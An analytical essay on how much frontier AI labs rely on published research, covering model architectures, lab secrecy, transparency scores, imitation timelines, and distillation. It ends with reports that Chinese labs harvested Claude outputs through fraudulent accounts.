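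OpenAI chose what to put in gpt-oss and may have left out valuable secrets. The larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, only about one and a half times as many as the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3, and it performed slightly below o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models. None of the work that the gpt-oss model card cites for the architecture first appeared after September 2023, nearly two years before the release. The card is therefore good evidence that OpenAI uses older public research, but it provides little evidence of how much the company gains from new papers.

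The card is also much less specific about training than about architecture. OpenAI describes the data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It says it used reinforcement learning "similar" to that used for o3, a closed model, to train the models to reason, but does not describe the algorithm. Data and reinforcement learning account for much of the recent progress in AI, so the parts outsiders can trace may not be the most important.

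### Google's Gemma models

Google's open-weight Gemma models have a closer connection to a closed family, Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Gemma 3 as "codesigned" with the Gemini models, and Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0. A method in Gemma is therefore somewhat more likely to be in Gemini too, though Gemma had to run on phones and laptops, which may have required different methods.

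Google DeepMind names the sources of some of the ideas in Gemma 3. It replaced one method of limiting the size of attention scores with another, called QK-norm, "inspired by" two papers from Google and one from Meta. It extended the model to longer texts by a process similar to one that Meta researchers published in 2023. Most of the model's layers attend only to nearby tokens, a technique that Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, traces to the Allen Institute's 2020 paper on a model called Longformer.

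Such credits don't reliably show how an idea reached a lab. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) cites a different paper, from 2020, for QK-norm. A citation may name the first paper on an idea, the one that led the lab to try it, or one that readers are likely to know.

Gemma 4 is better evidence than gpt-oss that closed labs still use new publications. Its position encoding is a variant from a 2025 paper by researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind, so that idea came only partly from outside the lab. In some layers, it also stores one set of numbers as both keys and values, which Google DeepMind credits to a 2026 paper by Kayyam and colleagues. Together these changes cut the memory those layers need for earlier tokens by up to 37.5%.

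Google DeepMind also cites OpenAI's 2024 work for Gemma 4's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, without publishing the training method, so Google could learn from o1 that the approach worked but had to get the method elsewhere.

The most direct sign of DeepSeek's influence is in the Gemma 3 report. Google DeepMind rewarded the model for correct answers to mathematics problems, citing the DeepSeek-R1 paper and Tülu 3, a training recipe that the Allen Institute and its collaborators published in November 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and by 8 March Gemma 3 already had preliminary results on a public leaderboard. If Google took the method from the R1 paper, it had at most 47 days to adapt it, train the model and submit it. That is possible because post-training is much shorter than pretraining,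 but Google may already have been using such rewards and cited R1 as the best-known example.

### What OpenAI's researchers have said about GRPO

OpenAI's staff have publicly praised GRPO, DeepSeek's method of reinforcement learning without a second model to predict rewards. Jerry Tworek, who helped lead the work on o1 and was then a vice-president of research, discussed it in October 2025 in The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks*. According to Kowalski, in *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*, Tworek said that GRPO's release helped many American labs with less advanced reinforcement learning programmes start training reasoning models sooner.

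Kowalski takes this as a sign that open work influences what the major labs do internally. Tworek's remark supports a narrower claim, because it concerns only labs that were behind in reinforcement learning. OpenAI was ahead, having released o1 four months before R1. On this account, OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, DeepSeek published a way to train them, and other American labs benefited most.

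Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, discussed GRPO in an interview at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. According to the notes to Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, he thought people had underrated it. He thought the algorithm mattered less than the move to rewards that a lab can trust, because software can check a mathematical answer but not a person's preference. OpenAI's researchers clearly studied the work, but neither Tworek nor McGrath says in these accounts that OpenAI adopted it.

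### Shared tools, tests and people

OpenAI trained gpt-oss with PyTorch, a framework from Meta, and with fast code written in Triton, a programming language for graphics chips. Google DeepMind relies more on its own software, but it trained Gemma with a version of a memory-saving scheme from Microsoft. It also chose compressed formats for Gemma that suit popular open-source programs such as llama.cpp. These tools save a lab years of engineering, but its rivals can use them too.

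Public tests also influence research, because labs use them to decide what to improve and to judge whether a change worked. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed models on MMLU, GPQA and other tests that outside researchers wrote or helped to write. But a lab that scores well on a university's test may have invented all the methods it used.

Hiring is harder to classify. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that researchers often move from universities with little compute to companies with a great deal. Philippe Tillet, for example, developed Triton at Harvard and published it with two colleagues in 2019. OpenAI's gpt-oss card now cites Triton and lists Tillet as a contributor to the model.

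OpenAI could have used Triton without hiring its inventor, but an inventor also knows which variants failed and how to extend the tool. Companies therefore get expertise from universities as well as papers. A lab that stopped reading new research would still depend on open science to train its staff.

### Amodei's essay on DeepSeek

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, assessed DeepSeek's published methods in unusual detail for the head of a closed lab in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote the essay in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, mainly to defend American limits on chip exports to China.

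Amodei thought the public should have been excited about DeepSeek-V3, released a month before R1, which he called "the real innovation". He singled out its handling of the key-value cache (the purpose of multi-head latent attention) and the way it pushed mixture-of-experts further than before. R1 interested him much less as research because it "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done with o1.

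He denied, however, that DeepSeek's low costs showed it was ahead. His reasoning used rough numbers:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year.
2. DeepSeek-V3 was worse than the leading American models by an amount equivalent to about a factor of two in cost.
3. A cost of 1/(4 × 2), or one eighth of what American models had cost a year earlier, would therefore have been normal.

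By this estimate, DeepSeek was on the trend at best. Amodei wrote that American companies would soon reach similar costs, and that "they won't do this by copying DeepSeek" but through their own usual improvements. Later in the essay, however, he predicted that to the extent American labs had not already discovered DeepSeek's efficiency methods, they and Chinese labs would soon apply them to much larger training runs.

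The two statements are compatible, because a lab can expect its costs to fall anyway and still use a good idea that a rival publishes. But Amodei did not say which of DeepSeek's methods Anthropic already had, so it is unclear how much the company stood to gain from them. He also had a reason to play down DeepSeek's lead, because he was a competitor and wanted to show that export controls were working. This makes his praise for V3 more credible than his claim that American labs did not need it.

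Amodei's essay also leaves out R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked examples. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a machine-reasoning competition, considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader asked whether the big labs already knew the result or Amodei was deliberately downplaying it. The answer is not clear from the essay.

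Later open-weight models from closed labs provide a partial test. Neither gpt-oss nor Gemma 4 uses multi-head latent attention, the cache method that impressed Amodei. OpenAI released gpt-oss six months after the essay and may have fixed the design earlier, but Google trained Gemma 4 on data that runs up to January 2025, eight months after DeepSeek published the method.

Both labs cut the cache in other ways. In gpt-oss-120b, half of the 36 layers look back only 128 tokens. Each of the other 18 stores

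2 × 8 × 64 = 1,024 numbers

for every token, because its 64 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values. At two bytes per number, this comes to about 37 kilobytes per token in a long text, against 70 for DeepSeek-V3, which has nearly six times as many parameters. This fits Amodei's expectation that American labs would become more efficient by their own route. It doesn't rule out that Claude, GPT or Gemini models use DeepSeek's method, because the best design for a very large model may differ from the best one for a small model.

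### When labs find the same solution independently

Even a close match between a closed lab's method and a published one would not prove that the lab copied it. All the labs want models that use less memory, run fast on similar chips and solve problems that a program can check. They also start from the same literature, so two of them may well reach the same solution independently.

DeepSeek and Moonshot published their reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, on the same day, 20 January 2025, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*. In Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, Lambert observes that the two reports read very similarly. Neither company could have based its model on the other's finished paper.

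The two companies were not fully independent either. Both knew that OpenAI had succeeded with o1, and both could read the GRPO paper, which had been public for eleven months. Their researchers may also have talked. Simultaneous discovery of this kind may depend on earlier publication, because shared papers make the next step easy for several labs to see.

The strongest evidence outsiders could use to tell whether a lab copied a method or discovered it independently would be a dated internal record, such as an experiment log or a code change. If the record showed the lab using the method before anyone published it, the lab could not have copied it from the paper. Release dates are much weaker evidence. Records of failed attempts would also help, because a lab that invented a method should have tried and rejected several versions, while one that copied it could start close to the final form.

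When only the finished model is available, the best clue that one lab copied another is a shared arbitrary detail, such as an unusual formula or a repeated mistake, because having the same need doesn't explain why both labs' models would contain it. Meta's Llama 4 has a similar overall design to DeepSeek-V3, but Raschka shows that the details differ. Llama 4 runs two large experts per token where DeepSeek-V3 runs nine small ones, puts expert layers only in every other block, and shares keys and values instead of compressing them.

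Two models' settings can also match without one lab having copied the other. The larger gpt-oss model selects 4 of 128 experts for each token and DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256, so both select 3.125%. But engineers usually choose powers of two for such settings, so matches like this will often occur by chance.

If closed labs would have found the same methods within a few months anyway, a decline in open research would delay their work but not deprive them of the ideas. Outsiders cannot tell from the models they can inspect whether this is true.

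### The Transformer and today's closed models

The strongest case of frontier labs depending on open research is still the Transformer. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI named its GPT models after it ("generative pre-trained transformer"). In his 2025 essay, Amodei described it as the basic architecture "that all of today's models use", and he was in a position to know this about Anthropic's closed models. Google's technical reports also confirm that two generations of its closed models, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5, use mixture-of-experts layers.

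Current closed models probably contain other published components. Rotary position encoding is a likely one, because OpenAI and Google both use it in open-weight models that share tokenizers or training methods with their closed ones. OpenAI's open-weight models also use mixture-of-experts layers, so its closed models probably do too. The evidence that closed models use DeepSeek's newer methods is weaker. DeepSeek-V3 impressed Amodei, and OpenAI's researchers spoke well of GRPO, but their labs may already have had methods that work as well.

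Outsiders have almost no evidence about how closed labs handle training data and reinforcement learning. If the leading labs' main advantages are in these areas, most of their recent progress could come from private work even if they use only public architectures.

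## What happened when leading labs published less

Closed labs largely stopped describing their methods after 2022, so outsiders know little about the recent ones. This change provides a rough test of how much publication matters. If frontier progress depended on what the leading labs published, it should have slowed once they published less.

### GPT-4 and the rules at Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March 2023, has one short passage on how the company built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer that OpenAI trained to predict the next token, using public and licensed data, and then adjusted with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. Rivals could have guessed most of what OpenAI disclosed. It had published far more detail about GPT-3 in that model's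 paper three years earlier.

OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving technical details out of its GPT-4 report, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Outsiders cannot easily tell which mattered more, because details that help a competitor would also help someone build a dangerous model. OpenAI's decision to describe the architecture of gpt-oss in 2025 fits both reasons, since that model was weaker than its best closed models and so less dangerous and less useful to rivals. A lab concerned only about safety could still show the details to auditors in confidence, and OpenAI said in the GPT-4 report that it was committed to independent auditing.

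Google DeepMind restricted publication later and less completely. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the article, which drew on seven current and former research scientists. They described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

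Three former researchers said Google DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini models look bad. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding a test result hides a model's faults from the public, but it does not stop other labs from learning how to build a model.

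DeepMind replied that the changes help researchers by making things clear early on, according to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us. The company did not deny that it had changed the rules.

A six-month delay is substantial in this field. The techniques from 2024 and 2025 with documented histories reached other labs' released models about 5 to 17 months after publication. An embargo would extend that to about 11 to 23 months, and the inventor could use the method in its own products throughout. Other labs can eventually read an embargoed paper, so the bigger loss would be papers that DeepMind never releases, which outsiders can't count. Google still publishes research, including the 2025 paper behind Gemma 4's position encoding.

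### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A team from Stanford and other American universities has measured companies' disclosure since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and compute, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and the company's policies. A company gets a point for each item it discloses adequately. In the 2024 edition, for example, GPT-4 got no point for the size of its training data, and the scorers quoted OpenAI's statement that it would not give such details (Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024)).

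Seven of the companies sent in reports on themselves. The team compiled the other six reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored the items separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, AI companies' average transparency score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31.

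The fall in the average probably exaggerates the change in behaviour. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, the team made several others stricter, and half as many companies sent in reports. Cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that fewer companies than before described the stages of training and the objective of each.

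The total score is also a poor measure of how much other labs can learn from a company. DeepSeek and OpenAI both belong to a middle group that averages 36 points, but they disclose very different things. OpenAI gets five of the seven points for monitoring its model after release, and DeepSeek gets none. For questions about how the company built the model, the order reverses. The table converts the percentages that Wan and colleagues report for four such topics into points:

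| Company | Sources of data (12) | Size and content of data (5) | Compute (9) | Model information (4) | Total (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Google | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

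Each score covers one main model per company. Mistral's was Medium 3, which it did not release for download, although it has released many others. The four companies that had released their model's weights scored highest in the table. This is partly because anyone with the weights can see a model's size and layout, so its developer gives away little by describing them. Even DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed almost nothing about their data.

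IBM's perfect score shows that a company can disclose all of this and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that a frontier lab could do the same, because IBM's Granite models are small. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million. Wan and colleagues observe that developers reveal the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

### Detailed reports from other labs

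The index gives no points for publishing a new method, so it understates what DeepSeek has given other labs through its papers on multi-head latent attention, GRPO and R1. It also excludes the Allen Institute for being a non-profit and does not score Moonshot, although both publish detailed reports.

Researchers kept publishing detailed work after 2023, but less of it came from the labs with the strongest models. Google, for example, cited work by DeepSeek and the Allen Institute as a source for part of Gemma 3's training.

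### More papers do not mean more disclosure

The number of scientific papers has grown quickly over the same period. Researchers in many fields post their work on arXiv, a free online archive, before or instead of publishing it in a journal. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the archive's figures:

| Month | Papers submitted |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
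| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions to the preprint archive doubled in eight years, then doubled again in the next two. Submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the archive's new limits on authors. The archive limited each person to two submissions a month from 1 October 2026, but it still received about 42,000 papers that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

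Much of this growth is due to AI making papers easier to write. The archive's staff complain of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers (Gault 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many of the weak papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

These totals do not show whether frontier labs disclose more or less. A count of papers gives the *GPT-4 Technical Report* the same weight as the paper that introduced the Transformer. The number of papers could double even if the few labs that train the largest models stopped describing how they do it. Having so many papers may even make useful ideas harder to find, although AI tools that read papers could offset this.

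### Why companies publish and why they stop

Publishing helps a company recruit because scientists build their reputations on papers. DeepMind long prided itself on its groundbreaking papers and on employing the best AI scientists. A lab that stops its researchers from publishing has to compensate them in other ways, such as higher pay or access to more chips.

Publishing also makes a company's claims more credible, and companies choose which claims to support. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Good scores attract customers and investors, whereas an account of the risks could be used in a lawsuit. Only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions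 overlapped with the training data.

Customers can also push companies to disclose more. The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the legal and practical risk, so it has reason to ask where the training data came from. For labs that release weights, a clear report and working code also make others more likely to adopt the model and improve the software around it.

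Some publications are meant to inform the public and governments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These figures can inform a debate about slowing AI development without teaching a rival how to train a better model.

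The main reason for labs to stop publishing is that their methods became commercially valuable. After OpenAI built ChatGPT on Google's Transformer, investors began to worry that Google had lost its early lead, and DeepMind became central to Google's effort to make money from AI. A lab in that position can easily see its next important paper as helping a competitor.

Companies also have a legal reason to say little about their training data. Copyright holders have sued several developers, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company may hide its data sources because disclosing them would help a plaintiff, even if it would be of little use to a competitor. Secrecy is therefore only a rough guide to the technical value of what a lab withholds.

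### The closure as a before-and-after test

March 2023 is a convenient date for when leading labs began publishing less, though they did so at different times. If progress had depended on their publications, trailing labs should have fallen further behind, because they could no longer read how the best models worked. The leaders should also have slowed if they had been relying on one another's papers. Models should have improved less for a given amount of compute, because labs would have had to rediscover one another's methods.

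Open-weight models stayed close behind closed ones, trailing by about 4.4 months according to a Mozilla estimate from September 2026. The frontier kept advancing too. On OSWorld, which tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks on a computer, agents' accuracy rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, close to the human level of 72.35%, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). A single test can overstate general progress, since developers train their models for the skills that popular tests measure. But OpenAI also introduced reasoning models in 2024, well after it had become secretive.

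The evidence on efficiency is mixed. The MIT regression found no further shared progress after mid-2024, which might reflect a loss of shared knowledge, but it covered mostly small models and no reasoning models. Estimates based on the cheapest model at each capability level show very rapid efficiency gains between 2023 and 2025.

People who think publication matters little can reasonably point to this record. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that secrecy would quickly bring progress to a halt was wrong. A milder slowdown is much harder to rule out, because labs also increased their training compute. Suppose that better methods had been making models 3.5 times as efficient each year and that secrecy cut this to 2 times. After two years, models would be 4 times as efficient as at the start instead of about 12 times, a loss of a factor of about 3. In the MIT regression, tenfold compute adds 0.79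 to the log-odds of a score, so the loss would be

0.79 × log₁₀(3.06) ≈ 0.38.

Over two years, the loss from secrecy would lower a score of 80% to about 73%. If compute grew a hundredfold over the same period, it would add 1.58 to the log-odds, about four times the loss from secrecy. Scores would still rise quickly, so someone looking only at the scores would not notice the loss.

To detect such a loss, researchers would have to know how much compute went into each model. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that no developer of a leading model has reported this. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and an error that large could easily hide a threefold loss. For almost all of the leading models of the past year, there is no estimate. By keeping these figures private, the labs have also made it harder to measure how their secrecy affects progress.

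The closure was also only partial. DeepSeek published the method behind R1 four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and labs have other ways to learn what their rivals keep secret. Those who think publication matters can argue that followers kept pace because other labs still published. On this reading, the period since 2023 shows that the field could manage with fewer papers from OpenAI and Google, but not that it could manage without detailed papers from anyone. It would be a stronger test if the Chinese labs also stopped publishing, which could happen if Beijing restricts the release of frontier models. If followers then fell further behind while their access to compute stayed the same, that would be good evidence that they had depended on those publications.

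Harm to basic research could take longer to appear, and by December 2026 DeepMind's rules had been public for only 20 months. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, warned that the rules would hinder technological advances. Her main example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. She found it hard to imagine the company releasing it so readily under the new rules.

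The history of mixture-of-experts layers suggests that early judgments of a paper's importance can be misleading. Google published a paper on these layers in 2017, but OpenAI did not use them in GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Someone assessing the paper then might have concluded that the field would have lost little if Google had kept it secret. Many of the strongest models now use such layers. Less than four years have passed since the GPT-4 report, so if a lab has withheld an equally important idea since then, the effect on the field might not be visible yet.

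## How labs catch up with models whose methods are secret

When a rival keeps its methods secret, a lab has three ways to keep up. It can invent better methods itself, work out what the rival did, or train its own model on the rival's outputs. In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asked whether each route helps a lab with little compute more than a lab with a lot, since otherwise it would not narrow the gap between them. The difference in compute can be large, as in 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

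Only invention can take a lab past the leader. The other routes mainly help it catch up, but a lab close behind needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead.

### Inventing faster than the leaders

A shortage of chips forces a lab to look for ways to use less compute, and may also make it more willing to try new methods. Leading labs' training runs are many times larger, so a failed run costs them far more, and they may stick to methods they trust. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention and GRPO with less compute than the leading labs had.

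Ho still expects the leaders to invent at least as fast as the labs behind them, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

Moonshot estimates that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which suggests how much a lab can gain through invention. That gain would have reduced a tenfold disadvantage in compute to a fourfold one if the leading labs had not become more efficient too. But most estimates of the whole field's efficiency gains fall between 2 and 10 times a year, so Moonshot may only have kept pace.

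### Rebuilding what a rival has shown to be possible

The spread of GPT-3 is unusually well documented. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, traces the development of nine models, including GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Outside researchers couldn't obtain an equally good model until 23 months after the paper, when Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3.

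Secrecy cannot explain most of the 23 months, since OpenAI had described GPT-3's design and training in detail. Cottier concludes that the main obstacle was compute, followed by a shortage of engineers who could train models of that size. He estimates that compute for GPT-3 cost about $12 million for the final training run and $49 million including all the experiments, compared with $1.7 million and $6 million for OPT-175B. The core team for OPT-175B had 11 people, while GPT-3's had 25.

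Part of that saving came from published research and free software, but more of it probably came from newer chips. The final run became about seven times cheaper, and the chips Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. If Meta got the full benefit of the better chips, everything else combined cut the cost by a factor of only about 1.2.

DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but by Cottier's account it didn't realise how useful one would be or how predictably models improve with size. He thinks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities did the most to speed up its imitators, ahead of donated compute and open training software. He also makes a rare attempt to express the value of a publication in time. His rough guess is that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling, another lab would have taken about six months to reach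 either result, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months.

Outside language models, a small team of academics came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, even though little information about it was public, according to Ho.

OpenAI disclosed less about o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which it released on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combines several tests into one score, on which R1 was still 12.1 points behind o1-preview. The updated R1-0528 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its figure for o1 is ten times as large, but speculative.

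DeepSeek already had a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, and had developed GRPO almost a year before R1. It could therefore add reasoning through post-training, without spending months building a new base model. OpenAI's direction was also partly visible. Cloutier and colleagues point to OpenAI's published paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing research on giving models more compute while they answer.

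Open-weight developers have since matched closed models at least as quickly. On tests of tasks such as programming and web research, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| First model | Later model | Time | What outsiders knew of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind), better | 7 months | Detailed paper |
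| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | OPT-175B (Meta), about equal | 23 months | Detailed paper |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | Academic version, nearly equal | 7 months | Limited information |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-R1, somewhat weaker | 4 months | Little |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | R1-0528 (DeepSeek), about equal | 8.5 months | Little |
| Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot), better on these tests | 4.8 months | Little |
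| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), better on these tests | 6 months | Little |

Rivals took no longer to match the models with secret methods than those with published methods. Other labs took about 5 to 17 months to adopt published techniques from 2024 and 2025, which is no faster than rivals matched the models with secret methods. Secrecy may still have an effect, because the cases differ in other ways. In 2020 few organisations could train a model of GPT-3's size, whereas by 2024 many labs had base models, tools and experienced staff.

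A lab can also match a model's score without recovering the method behind it. DeepSeek may have reached o1's level with a different method, and developers can train specifically for public tests. K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their own work. The list also omits any secret method whose gains nobody outside the lab noticed.

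### Why it helps to know that something is possible

Ho attributes fast imitation partly to the "four minute mile" effect. When one lab succeeds, others learn that the goal is within reach and put more effort into it. The name refers to Roger Bannister, who in 1954 became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. Other runners soon did the same.

The effect follows from how a lab chooses its projects. Suppose that an idea costs $20 million to test and would be worth $100 million if it worked. A lab that gives it a 10% chance expects to get back

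0.1 × $100 million = $10 million,

so it doesn't try. If a rival then releases a product that seems to depend on the idea, the lab may raise its estimate to 70%. It now expects $70 million, and the test is clearly worth the money. The rival has not explained anything about how to do it.

A finished product also narrows the search for its method. If a lab has ten equally plausible approaches and only one works, it will try 5.5 on average to find it. If a rival's product rules out eight of the others, the average falls to 1.5. Users of o1, for example, could see that it spent longer on harder problems, which helped other labs choose what to try.

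This knowledge does not clearly favour labs with little compute. GPT-3 prompted DeepMind, which had plenty of compute, to build a similar model much sooner than a university group could. Ho also points out that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders moved on. The delay is shorter if the lab can apply the method to an existing base model, as DeepSeek did.

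Imitation also doesn't remove the need for experiments. Ho notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

### How distillation works

Developers call the model that learns by distillation the student and the other model the teacher. If they have the teacher's weights, they can see the probability it gives to every possible next token, and they can train the student to reproduce all of them. For each token, training reduces

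loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens.

A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text, in which each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. The student trains on −log q(v) for the token the teacher produced. Over many examples, this averages out to the same loss as training on the full probabilities, because each token appears as often as those probabilities imply. If a teacher answers a question "yes" 80% of the time, about 800 of 1,000 answers will be "yes", and the student can learn the 80% from them. Text therefore carries much of the same information, but the student needs more examples. Most people call training on a teacher's text distillation, though Ho considers the term inaccurate.

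A teacher model's reasoning is particularly useful because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes an early example. In November 2024, two months after the release of o1-preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported collecting about 5,000 answers from o1. They translated these to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

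### How much distillation improves a model

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
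| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, about 21 times as many as the student, though it uses only slightly more than the student for each token. The smallest student still solved most of the MATH problems but did poorly on the other two tests. On GPQA, it scored only about 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

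These scores show how much of the teacher's ability the students retain at each size. To find out how much compute distillation saved, Ho compared the students with models not trained on R1's outputs. Matching the students' GPQA scores without distillation would have taken several times as much pretraining compute, and matching their MATH scores would have taken at least a hundred times as much. Ho considers this difference suspicious because it suggests that one or two tests are a poor guide to general ability.

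Broader comparisons suggest a smaller gain from distillation. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Its recipe combined distillation with many other methods, so Ho treats a sixfold saving as the most that distillation could have contributed. OpenAI's smaller models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, including those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

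Ho tentatively estimates that learning from a stronger outside model reduces the compute a lab needs by a factor of several, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. Only trailing labs can gain this way, because the leading lab has no stronger model to learn from.

Distillation has other limits. A student model may do well on the tests its developers chose but worse elsewhere. Leading labs can keep their strongest models private or offer them only to selected customers. A model also needs to learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many settings, so a follower must still build and pay for its own reinforcement learning.

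### The accusations against Chinese labs

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude without permission to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs without permission.

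Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from technical records of the traffic, in some cases with supporting evidence from other companies. The campaigns focused on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

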